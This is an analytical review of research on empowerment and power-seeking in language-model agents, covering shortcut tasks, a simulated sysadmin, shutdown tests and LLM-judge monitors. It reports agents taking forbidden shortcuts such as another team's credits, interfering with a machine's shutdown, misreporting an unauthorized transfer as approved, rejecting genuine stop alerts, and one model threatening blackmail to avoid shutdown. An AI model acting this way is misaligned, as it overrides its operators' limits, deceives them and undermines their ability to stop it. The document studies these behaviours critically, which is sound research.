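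The estimates also made sense. They were lowest where immovable boxes shut the agent in, higher where it had an open route, and highest where it could push the boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, they were higher when the disks were spread over several rods. Moves that broke the rules, and so changed nothing, scored much lower than legal ones.

For a harder test, a small language model rewrote the observations in varied wording. The table gives the average effective empowerment in bits:

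| Method | Gridworld | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Counting exact states | 0.134 | 0.295 |
| EELMA, fixed wording | 0.149 | 0.223 |
| Counting, varied wording | 0.011 | 0.082 |
| EELMA, varied wording | 0.155 | 0.025 |

EELMA handled varied wording well in the gridworld, but in the Tower of Hanoi it lost almost all of the signal and did worse than counting. Its average estimate there was 0.27 bits too low, yet the study's main text reports a typical error of only 0.127 bits. These figures are hard to reconcile unless they come from different runs or weight the states differently. Some of the rewording was also poor. In one example, disks 4, 3, 2 and 1 became "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first".

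*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* adapts the method to recordings of simulated robots. The resulting map was reasonable but noisy, and showed only the coarser differences between places.

### Reasoning and memory

Every agent that plays a game faces the same rules, so differences in effective empowerment mainly reflect how agents use the available control. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Showing the agent its previous three steps, instead of none, raised effective empowerment from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. In both cases, average reward changed in the same direction as effective empowerment.

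Larger Qwen2.5 models had more effective empowerment than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2 models. Adding boxes or disks widened the gap between the agents' effective empowerment and the maximum. Plenty of control was still available, but the agents used a smaller share of it.

### The bound on average reward

The claim that effective empowerment indicates capability rests partly on a theorem by Myers and colleagues. For a sufficiently long horizon,

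√E ≤ (β/e) J, or equivalently J ≥ (e/β) √E

J is the agent's average reward over many possible goals, on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is about 2.718. E is effective empowerment added up over time, with later steps counting less, and is measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), so a higher β means it favors better actions more strongly. With β = 5, the average reward is at least 0.11 when E is 0.04 and at least 0.22 when E is 0.16.

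The theorem assumes that rewards are spread uniformly, so that no state is more likely than another to be valuable, and that the agent can reach every state. The proof has three steps:

1. In the very distant future, the direct effect of any one action has faded. What the action reveals about the future state, it reveals through the agent's goal, so it can't reveal more about the state than about the goal.
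2. Actions reveal the goal only if the agent chooses differently for different goals, which means departing from random choice.
3. An agent of this kind departs from random choice only to the extent that some actions are worth more than others. A lot of information therefore requires a high average reward.

As in the errand example, the first step of the proof treats actions as informative about the distant future because they reveal what the agent is trying to do, not because each action has a lasting effect.

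Ji and colleagues prove a related bound without assuming that the agent chooses in this noisy way. Each state gets an independent random reward from a bell curve centered on zero, and the agent picks the best skill it has learned. With a uniform baseline over states, its average reward is at least about half the mutual information between skills and future states, in natural units. The bound is most informative when the agent has strong control over a few distinct outcomes, and it loosens as the number of skills grows.

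Both results set only a minimum, so an agent with less effective empowerment can still earn more reward. The guarantee in the first theorem also gets weaker as β rises, and nobody knows the right β for a language model. Song and colleagues' version of J includes a bonus for unpredictable choices, so a high J need not mean that the agent completes more tasks. Most importantly, real tasks reward a few particular outcomes rather than all states alike, so experiments are needed to test whether effective empowerment predicts success on them.

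### Web browsing

Song and colleagues first looked for this relationship in WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on copies of real kinds of websites. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four sites, using extra tasks written by a language model to collect enough transcripts. They measured performance by discounted reward, which gives less credit for slower successes. The table shows effective empowerment and the share of tasks solved for the three OpenAI models:

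| Site | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.42 bits, 11% | 0.51 bits, 14% | 0.38 bits, 12% |
| Reddit | 0.42 bits, 5% | 0.71 bits, 14% | 0.39 bits, 17% |
| Shopping Admin | 0.36 bits, 9% | 0.46 bits, 15% | 0.36 bits, 17% |
| Shopping | 0.50 bits, 16% | 0.69 bits, 13% | 0.55 bits, 15% |

The study reports correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between effective empowerment and discounted reward on GitLab, Reddit and Shopping Admin. These correlations are weaker evidence than they sound because they depend heavily on GPT-4o, which had the highest value of both. On GitLab and Reddit, o3 had less effective empowerment than GPT-4o-mini but earned more reward. The study labels the figures as rank correlations, but the published values for the three OpenAI models give rank correlations of 0.5 on GitLab and Reddit and 1 on Shopping Admin. The linear correlations for the same models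 are 0.94 on GitLab, 0.86 on Reddit and 0.83 on Shopping Admin, so the reported figures are probably linear correlations.

Discounting also changes the ranking on Reddit and Shopping Admin, where o3 solved more tasks than GPT-4o but took more steps, which lowered its discounted reward. GPT-4o ranks first by both effective empowerment and discounted reward, but not by success rate.

There was no clear relationship on the Shopping site. Typical tasks, such as finding the price range of a photo printer, require the agent to compare numbers after it finds the right pages. Song and colleagues suggest that reasoning, rather than control over the site, limited performance.

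Across all 16 combinations of model and site, pooled together, the rank correlation was 0.39, higher than for simpler measures such as the variety of pages visited (0.16) or of actions taken (0.09). But with only 16 points, a correlation of 0.39 isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

### Invented tools and the wrong website

In τ-bench, the agent acts as a customer-service representative and calls software tools to look up and change records. Song and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In the airline version, the models solved 28% to 34% of tasks. Effective empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did discounted reward.

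In the retail version, the order was reversed. All three models solved only 3% to 7% of tasks, and the smaller ones invented many tools that didn't exist. Different invalid calls produced different error messages, so the reply carried a lot of information about the action even though no customer's record had changed. The estimate was correct for a sensor that reads the text of the replies, since the agent did control which error appeared. Measuring changes to the shop's records instead would exclude this control from the score.

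In 43 of Qwen2.5-32B's 106 runs on the test copy of Reddit, the agent went to outside addresses, most often the real Reddit. Song and colleagues call this behavior "jailbreaking", but they also attribute it to confusion between the copy and the real site. It is better evidence that the agent was lost than that it wanted more freedom. The agent's effective empowerment was about as high as that of GPT-4o-mini and o3, although it performed poorly. The outside pages gave it more varied results without helping with its task.

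### Logging in

In the part of the study closest to power-seeking, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the Shopping Admin site, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. Logging in earned no reward by itself, but it gave the agent access to most of the site.

GPT-4o logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step, and in none of 20 runs when it couldn't. GPT-4o-mini never succeeded in 182 runs. For GPT-4o with memory, typing valid login details had an average effective empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid details. The true value for invalid details can't be below 0, so their average error was at least 0.094 bits, more than a third of the value for valid details. The difference is still statistically significant.

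Averaged over individual actions, typing a valid username scored 0.448 bits and typing a valid password only 0.210, even though a username doesn't give access by itself. A likely explanation is that an agent that types the right username has usually found the password too and is about to enter it, so the username predicts the login without causing it. This may be useful for monitoring because the warning comes earlier, but it makes the score a poor guide to which action gave the agent access.

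Song and colleagues write in their plain-language summary that the method highlights moments when an agent gains "unexpected access or influence". The access in this experiment was expected, because the agent had to log in to do its task and its prompt gave the address of the page with the credentials. Like the door code in the earlier example, the password was worth finding because it gave control over something the agent needed. The comparison also covers only valid and invalid login attempts, so it doesn't show how often a monitor based on EELMA would flag harmless actions.

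### How to test for a preference

Ji and colleagues give the example of a hiker who climbs to a peak where many trails begin and then walks down one of them. EELMA measures how much the choice of trail reveals about where the hiker ends up. A preference for control would show in the decision to climb when the hiker could have reached the same destination without climbing.

A test for this preference needs two routes that complete the task equally well but leave the agent with different amounts of empowerment. Suppose an agent has to switch off one of four alarms and can take one of two keys. The first key works only on that alarm, the second works on all four, and either can switch it off in one command. Afterwards, each command can switch one alarm on or off, or do nothing. With four more commands, an agent holding the first key can leave its alarm on or off, which is 1 bit of empowerment.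 An agent holding the second key can leave the four alarms in any of 16 combinations, which is 4 bits.

The experimenter should calculate these values from the rules of the environment rather than estimating them from transcripts. The test needs to detect an agent that takes the second key and never uses it again, which has 4 bits of empowerment but no effective empowerment.

Several other explanations for the choice have to be ruled out:

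- **Wording and order.** The keys need neutral names, and their order should be random. Otherwise the agent may simply like the first item or the word "master".
- **Ignorance.** The agent has to know what each key opens. Without that knowledge, its choice says nothing about control.
- **Reliability.** Both keys must work every time, and the agent must have reason to believe it. Otherwise it may take the second as insurance.
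- **Later usefulness.** Some agents should learn that the session ends with the task, and others that more tasks will follow. As with the extra password discussed earlier, interest that depends on future tasks points to usefulness.

The experimenter can then vary how many alarms the second key opens. If the agent cares about control, its preference for that key should disappear when both keys open the same number. If getting the second key took an extra command, the experimenter could see whether the agent still chose it. With 400 runs per experiment, an agent with no preference would choose the second key between 45% and 55% of the time in about 19 experiments out of 20, so even a modest preference would be detectable.

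As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that compares equally good routes by their computed empowerment. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It gave agents 544 tasks with six tools each. Every tool could complete the task, but three had more access than the task required. The tools with less access sometimes failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection.

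GPT-5.2 chose a high-access tool first in 5 of the 544 tasks, whereas an agent choosing at random would have done so in about half. It switched to a high-access tool in 13 more tasks after trying one low-access tool, and in another 35 after trying two. This looks much more like trying to finish the task than preferring access. Some smaller models used high-access tools in more than half of all tasks.

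Access also differs from empowerment. One of the five kinds of excess access that Yang and colleagues studied is seeing more data than necessary, which may let an agent read more without letting it change anything. An agent also may not know which tool has more access. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tests whether telling the agent helps, by including each tool's level of access in its description. After a failure, this often only delayed the agent's switch to a more powerful tool. Adding an instruction to use the least access necessary worked more consistently.

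Another approach is to have language models judge whether an agent's behavior amounts to power-seeking, as in *SysAdmin* (2026). Its judges flagged too many actions, partly because it is often unclear what a task requires. With the two keys, nobody has to judge what the task requires, because either key is enough. The 3-bit difference in empowerment between them follows from the rules.

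## Whether language-model agents seek access, resources and continued operation

Evidence that an agent wants control is stronger when the agent takes more control than its task needs, even though it could finish the task by ordinary means. The extra control could be access to accounts and files, resources such as money or computing time, or continued operation after the agent should have stopped. Looking for a password is weak evidence if the agent can't do its job without one, because the search is then sensible planning. An agent that breaks a rule doesn't necessarily want control either, since the rule may have been the only obstacle to finishing the task.

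This standard is looser than the two-key test because nobody has to calculate how much empowerment each route provides. But the experimenter still has to show that the ordinary route works and that the extra control wasn't part of the assignment. Many of the best-known results fail to meet one of these requirements.

### Seven office jobs with a shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven jobs of the kind a remote office assistant might do from a computer's command line. Each job has an official procedure, which the agent can read about in the files it finds there, and a shortcut that the prompt doesn't mention:

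| Job | Official route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Get a ledger report through an audit | Correct the ledger and run the official check | Draw on a restricted reserve |
| Keep a cloud service within its budget | Reduce usage and request an extension | Take credits from another team |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use the assigned account and request priority | Use a more privileged account |
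| Continue a software rollout during maintenance | Roll out in stages and pause if necessary | Override the maintenance stop |
| Save a model's training run from a cost cut | Save a copy and request an extension | Disable the cost controls |
| Finish an analysis before the machine is retired | Request an extension and submit officially | Interfere with the machine's shutdown |
| Answer support tickets across several shifts | Use the approved handoff queue | Keep hidden notes for later sessions |

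Some of these shortcuts, such as acquiring resources and resisting shutdown, are textbook examples of instrumental convergence, while others are just convenient. A program checks the computer's final state to determine whether the agent finished the job and whether it took the shortcut, so the score doesn't depend on how the agent explains itself.

Each model attempted each job three times under eight sets of conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two models accounted for 66.3% of these cases. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while the other eight models averaged 2.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in 168 runs each, although their true rates could still be as high as about 2%.

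The results varied as much by job as by model. The cloud budget, the rollout and the retiring machine produced 73 of the 86 cases, and the other four jobs, including the training run and the hidden notes, produced 13. An agent that generally seeks control should take it in many kinds of situations, and these agents mostly didn't. The figure for the retiring machine is also hard to interpret, because the program counted faked submissions of the analysis together with attempts to keep the machine running.

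### Needed, useful and useless shortcuts

The eight conditions varied what the agent was allowed to do and what it would gain by doing it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report the first and last counts in this table directly, and the others follow from the differences they report and the total of 86:

| Condition | Official route | Shortcut | Shortcut taken, out of 210 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
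| Baseline | Open | Forbidden, useful | 4 |
| Agent told that it is monitored | Open | Forbidden, useful | 6 |
| Vague policy | Open | Unclear, useful | 14 |
| Critical stakes | Open | Forbidden, useful | 4 |
| Critical stakes, framed as existential | Open | Forbidden, useful | 3 |
| Permission | Open | Permitted, useful | 17 |
| Permission without benefit | Open | Permitted, useless | 1 |
| Blocked route | Blocked | Forbidden, useful | 37 |

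The headline rate of 5.1% therefore combines different kinds of behavior. In 37 cases the official route was blocked, so the agent could finish only by breaking a rule. In 18 cases the agent had permission, and in 14 the policy was vague. In the remaining 17 cases, the agent took a forbidden shortcut although the official route was open, which is 2.0% of the 840 runs under those conditions. The official route was sufficient, since agents finished 98.9% of the jobs when it was open, nearly always without the shortcut.

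Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, raising the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. In one pair of runs, both GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 reduced the cloud service's usage and asked for an extension, but were still 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

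Higher stakes made no visible difference. They make success more important but don't change what the agent needs to succeed. With only four cases in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, since a true doubling of the rate would have added only about four cases.

The two conditions with permission are the most informative about empowerment. Agents took the shortcut 17 times when it helped with the job and once when it didn't, a drop of 7.6 percentage points. An agent that wanted control for its own sake would have less reason to care whether the shortcut helped, so this result favors the explanation that agents seek control when it is useful for their task.

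This result doesn't rule out a preference for empowerment. First, nobody calculated how many new options the useless shortcut would have opened. If it opened none, an empowerment maximizer would have ignored it too. Second, the program recorded only whether agents used a shortcut, and an empowerment maximizer may keep an option available without using it, like the Sokoban player that stood beside the box. An agent that liked having another team's credits within reach, but left them there, would have the same score as one that didn't care about them.

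The transcripts also suggest that the agents were trying to finish their jobs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had three language models review all 86 cases, and the review supported reading 83 of them as shortcuts taken to complete the task. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official route first. In 69, it had opened a document that set out the relevant limits before it acted, so most of the agents were unlikely to be ignorant of the rules. The other three cases may be scoring errors. In two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed the official procedure and declined to interfere with the shutdown.

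Some agents also misreported what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, described an unauthorized transfer as approved by the finance department. Such misreports could be attempts to deceive or careless summaries, and the transcripts aren't enough to tell which.

A follow-up test used the two Gemini models and the three jobs with the most cases, and blocked the official route again. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them to report obstacles instead of breaking rules reduced this to 4 of 18, as did stating the job's specific limit. A third version let the agent officially report that it was blocked, which counted as finishing the job. The models took the shortcut in 4 of those 18 runs, and the other 14 ended with an accepted report. If the models had been seeking the credits or the running machine for their own sake, the option to report the problem should not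 have made them take the shortcut less often. With 18 runs per version, the sizes of these effects are very uncertain.

### Running a Linux server

In those office jobs, the agent had to take extra steps to get more control, whereas *SysAdmin* gives it a lot of access from the start, as the administrator of a simulated Linux server. Seven models each worked through a series of ten maintenance tasks, ten times under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in all. The researchers counted an action as power-seeking if the agent acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task required. One example would be an agent giving itself permanent access while setting up remote logins for someone else.

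A language model acting as judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. Corrected for the judge's errors, the rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other five models had rates between 0.3% and 1.5%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate corresponds to about 22 of its 400 tasks, more than half the total for all seven models, but much of it seems to come from confusion. The prompt listed the names of all the upcoming tasks, and Gemini often finished one task and started the next without waiting for instructions, guessing from the name what to do. A judge may reasonably flag this unrequested work as an agent expanding its own role, but Gemini appears to have treated the list as its assignment. The researchers note that its score would have been lower if they had counted hallucinations separately.

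The judge also missed some cases, because the researchers had adjusted it to ignore unneeded uses of *sudo*, a command that runs another command with administrator rights, where this was standard practice among human administrators. The adjustment makes sense if the aim is to find alarming behavior, but the standard at the start of this section is meant to detect the use of rights that the task doesn't require. The corrected rates therefore describe fairly flagrant cases and reveal little about a milder habit of taking more access than necessary, which Yang and colleagues found in some smaller models.

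The rates are also accurate only if the judge missed almost nothing. Human reviewers read a sample of the 2,749 tasks it had passed, found no missed cases, and assumed that the rest were harmless too. If 1% of those tasks were missed cases, the true total would be 67 instead of 40. To test the judge, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and to persist when told to stop, and the judge flagged all 40 of these runs. This shows that it detects blatant power-seeking, but not that it would detect subtle cases.

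In two of the four conditions, the prompt included a warning that the agent would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. An agent that valued its continued operation should have tried harder to secure it. The judge flagged 1.0% of tasks with the warning and 2.0% without it. When the prompt included a notice that people would review the work for shortcuts, the judge flagged 2.1% with or without the warning.

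When its pass rate was below the threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 often responded to the threat by repairing tasks it had failed earlier, and it said openly that it was doing this to avoid termination. It never took extra privileges or hid what it was doing. An agent that only followed instructions might have done the same, since the prompt had set a target and Opus tried to meet it by doing more of the work.

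Task difficulty mattered more than the threat. The judge flagged 8.7% of the tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. This fits the finding from the office jobs that agents seek more control when the ordinary approach fails. Hallucinations may explain part of the difference, since the pattern was clear for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 but not for most of the other models. Longer transcripts also give agents more chances to do something the judge will flag.

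### Stop requests that looked forged

Partway through some runs, *SysAdmin* sent the agent a security alert with instructions to abandon its task. The alert's verification code matched the one in the agent's initial instructions, so the agent should have obeyed. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of its runs.

The models objected to the request for different reasons. GPT-5.2 called it unverified and asked for a signed message. Grok 4 treated it as an attempt to trick it into ignoring its safety instructions. Opus argued that a genuine alert would have arrived as a system message, which carries the operator's instructions, and that an attacker who had seen the code could have sent this one as an ordinary user message. It was in fact a user message, but it came from the researchers, who had no way to send Claude models a system message in the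 middle of a conversation.

A refusal looks the same whether the agent is guarding against impostors or against interruption. Developers train agents to resist forged instructions, so some suspicion is intended, and the researchers sensibly scored these refusals separately from power-seeking. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by sending the same alert through a channel the agent trusts, or by sending a suspicious message that tells it to keep working. If the agent believed only the message to keep working, that would suggest it prefers to continue.

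Grok 4 refused about twice as often when threatened with termination, which fits self-preservation better than the other refusals do. But a prompt that mentions termination may also make a later order to stop look more like a trick. Either way, the agent keeps working when it should stop, so the reason makes little practical difference to the operator at the time. Stopping for a false alarm would usually only delay the work, so there is a good case for training agents to stop even when they doubt the sender.

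### Two instructions that conflict

The most widely discussed shutdown experiment, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, produced much higher rates. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes it as the most comprehensive assessment so far. Thirteen models had to solve a series of math problems, requesting each new problem with a command. Partway through, they received a message that the next request would shut them down. The experimenters counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

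As Thorstad points out, this resistance isn't very surprising, since the models had been told to complete a task and had no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the models were told to comply even if it interfered with their task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

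Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed in July 2025 that the cause was ambiguity. The models had one instruction to finish the problems and another to allow the shutdown, with no indication of which mattered more. They built a similar environment and first tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting anything but an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply. With a simple advance warning to allow shutdown, the model complied in 84% of 1,000 runs. When the prompt also made clear that shutdown took precedence and explained how to comply, it complied every time. The same instructions worked for o3 and o4-mini. Thorstad notes that the models still complied every time when they learned that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

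A control experiment is even more relevant to whether models value continued operation. The researchers used the original, unclarified instructions but sent the shutdown request only after the models had submitted their answers. All three models complied every time. Finishing the task no longer gave them a reason to resist, but a goal of staying in operation for its own sake would have given them as much reason as before.

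Ambiguity isn't the whole explanation, however. A model may infer that staying on would help it finish its task, but still comply with shutdown because it gives more weight to a clear instruction. The clarified prompt's success is compatible with this reasoning, which is all that the theory of instrumental convergence requires. The result is evidence against a strong preference for survival, but not against the tendency of an unfinished task to give a model a reason to avoid shutdown. That tendency could still cause harm, because no operator can foresee and resolve every conflict between instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also didn't test Grok 4, which had been the hardest model to dissuade from resisting shutdown.

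Thorstad mainly objects to using the experiment as evidence about catastrophes. The models did no significant harm by solving a few more math problems, and most of the shutdown resistance that persisted despite an explicit instruction came from one of the thirteen models. These results are weak evidence that an agent would resist shutdown while causing a disaster.

### Whether the scenario produces the behavior

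In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute had already raised broader doubts about experiments of this kind. They compare the experiments with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Those projects produced striking anecdotes, such as that of Washoe, a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace systematically analyzed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

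Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that the developers don't share. They argue that much of it relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and uses language that attributes beliefs and wishes to models. They want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

Some critics of shutdown tests argue that the story is what makes the results seem menacing. They argue that a model wavering between finishing a task and shutting down is formally the same as a model that has to recommend one dessert, learns that another is better, and wavers between them. Nobody would cite the dessert case as evidence of a threat to humanity. They also object to comparing models with perfect behavior. Models make random errors, so an occasional departure from instructions doesn't show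 that a model is biased in a particular direction.

The comparison with dessert is sound as a point about causes, but it goes a little too far, because a wrong dessert doesn't take away anyone's ability to correct the model. An experiment on shutdown needs a matched version in which the conflict between instructions is just as strong but neither instruction concerns control. If models waver equally often in both versions, the result reflects how they handle conflicting instructions.

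In the best-known example of apparent self-preservation, the model also had no ordinary way to meet its goal. In a fictional scenario, a Claude 4 model read emails suggesting that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. According to Summerfield and colleagues, the experimenters acknowledged in their supplementary material that the scenario excluded other ways of meeting the model's goal and put the model under strong pressure. The experiment shows that a model can do something seriously harmful when a scenario leaves it no other way to succeed, but it does not measure how often a model would do so in ordinary work.

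*Instrumental Choices* answers several of these criticisms because it uses matched conditions and a program checks the outcome. Agents took the permitted but useless shortcut in 1 of 210 runs (0.5%), which also gives a rough baseline for pointless actions. They took forbidden shortcuts in 2.0% of runs when the official route was open, and with so few cases, the difference could be chance. The effect of blocking the official route is far too large to be chance. *SysAdmin* is more open to the criticism because its results depend on a judge's opinion of what each task required.

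In March 2026, Mia Hopman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ordinary conditions. According to a summary by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, Hopman's team gave agents realistic opportunities to preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals from change. Scheming was rare, but how often it occurred depended heavily on short additions to the prompt that encouraged the agent to take more initiative. The two studies' rates aren't comparable, because Hopman's team counted only covert pursuit of misaligned goals, while shortcuts in the office jobs counted whether or not the agent hid them.

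Imitation could explain this sensitivity, because the additions give the model the role of a determined, independent agent. But the model could also interpret the additions as instructions from an operator who wants it to overstep its usual limits.

Imitation may also explain why models in University of California research acted to preserve other models, as Fortune (2026) reported. The researchers suggested that models may have learned this from human data, since people protect those they love and even strangers they empathize with. They also considered a general reluctance to harm other agents. Keeping another model running doesn't obviously give an agent more options of its own, so empowerment is a poor explanation unless the other model could help it later. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues class this work as a stress test built around a threat to another model, so it doesn't show what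 agents do in everyday work.

### Newer models

These experiments used models older than the strongest ones in use at the end of 2026, and most of the evidence on the newer models comes from their developers. OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in tests with realistic browsing and workplace settings. These actions include unauthorized transactions, excessive access and circumvention of controls.

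This is evidence of improvement on the relevant behavior, but the category is broad. It also includes data loss, which can result from carelessness, and an agent may take excessive access because it is rushing, because the task seems to need it or because it prefers to have it. OpenAI also writes that its results show the need for auditing methods beyond reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The same caution applies to several of the explanations above, because they rely partly on what models wrote about their own reasons.

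Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents that nobody had staged to test for power-seeking. Claude reached data restricted by a token or a fee, got around limits on a tool for retrieving web pages, ran server commands that it wasn't meant to run, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some cases involved the websites of US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September.

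These incidents are good evidence that agents sometimes take access they weren't given, even outside scenarios written to provoke it. Three of the four kinds concern access, and none concerns keeping the model in operation. An incident would show a preference for control only if Claude could also have got what it needed in a permitted way. Restricted data may be the only source for an answer, and then the incident resembles the office jobs with a blocked route.

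The system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards, appeared in November 2026. It covers escapes from closed test environments, bias in the model's own favor, and whether the model protects its goals from training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the card's conclusion that the risk from misalignment remains "low". That rating is about overall danger, so a low-risk model could still have a mild preference for extra access if the preference rarely led to harm.

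A direct comparison would be more informative than an overall rating, and it wouldn't be expensive. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues have published their code and estimate that repeating all 1,680 runs with the original ten models would cost about $300.

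## Whether language-model agents explore, gather extra information and keep options open

Empowerment maximization predicts conspicuous behavior, such as taking another team's credits or ignoring a shutdown order. It also predicts less noticeable habits. The agent explores where doing so could give it more control, collects information it can act on, and avoids steps it can't undo. Careful workers have the same habits for other reasons, so seeing them often in an agent isn't enough to show that it is interested in control.

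### Exploration in Little Alchemy 2

The closest comparison between language models' choices and an empowerment score comes from the online game Little Alchemy 2. A player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time to make new ones. For example, fire and earth make lava. Each new element stays in the inventory permanently. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything.

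In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analyzed 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 people. They defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements a player could make by combining it with any other element in the game. "Human" leads to 83 elements and "alien" to one.

Channel capacity, by contrast, describes the player's whole inventory, in bits, and includes only what the player can make within the horizon. Suppose a player could make 50 different new elements with one more combination. If "nothing new" counts as a further result, one-step empowerment is log₂ 51 = 5.67 bits. If the player makes "human" and already has everything needed for its 83 products, one-step empowerment rises to log₂ 133 = 7.06 bits. Making "alien" leaves it at 5.67 bits, because one new option replaces the one just used.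 The game never takes an element away, so it can test whether players look for new options but not whether they protect old ones.

Players don't know the recipes in advance. To approximate their guesses, Brändle and colleagues trained neural networks on parts of the recipe list and estimated the empowerment of a combination c as

E(c) = P(c works) × Σ P(c makes i) E(i), summed over all elements i

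where E(i) is the number of elements that i can lead to. They then compared each combination a player chose with a random one that the player could have chosen. They also gave each combination an uncertainty score, which is higher for elements the player has used less often. Both scores helped predict people's choices, with a weight of 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for uncertainty.

Players' preference for combinations that work explains part of the empowerment weight, because a combination that fails has no empowerment. To control for this, Brändle and colleagues compared each chosen combination with a random one when either both worked or both failed. The weight for empowerment, now based on the true recipes, was only 0.08, though still clearly above zero. In another version of the game, scrambled pictures and meaningless names hid what the elements were, and the preference for empowering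 elements disappeared. This suggests that people look for options in this game only when they can guess which elements offer them.

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, gave the game to language models. Each prompt contained the rules, the current inventory and the earlier attempts, and each model had 500 attempts:

| Player | Average number of elements found | Weight on empowerment |
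|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | Near zero |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | Near zero |
| GPT-4o | 35 | Near zero |
| People | 42 | Positive |
| o1 | 177 | Higher than people's |

People could stop whenever they liked and made 158 attempts on average, so the human average understates what they could have done with 500. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, as o1 does, performed about as well as people. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step and giving it strategic hints did not significantly improve its performance.

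Pan and colleagues also looked for an explanation inside Llama 3.1 70B using sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal activity into separate features. The features that best matched uncertainty and the model's eventual choice were in the first two of its 80 layers, while the one that best matched empowerment was in layer 72. Pan and colleagues conclude that the model decides before it has processed how much an element could lead to. But later layers can still change the choice, even though an early feature correlates with it. Switching off the empowerment feature further reduced the model's weight on empowerment, which suggests that the late layer did influence its choices.

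o1's high empowerment weight is only modest evidence that it prefers having options. Pan and colleagues' regression includes the trial number, uncertainty and empowerment, so it can't separate a preference for empowering elements from a preference for combinations that work. They also raised an element's empowerment score after each success and lowered it after each failure, so a model that kept using elements that had already worked would appear to seek empowerment. The models were told that the aim was to create new elements, which makes versatile elements useful for the task. o1's training data may also have included some of the game's recipes.

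On its 200th attempt, for example, DeepSeek-R1 chose to combine "city" and "water". Its reasoning was that the pair was untried and might make a port or harbor. The reasoning covered whether the combination would work, but not what a harbor could lead to. No comparable analysis of newer models appears to exist, so the finding that most models ignore empowerment may be out of date.

### Exploration in an open world

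An empowerment maximizer learned to gather wood and make tools in the survival game Crafter. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared adults and children with reinforcement-learning agents in the same game. People could play for up to 20 minutes, and nobody told them the goal.

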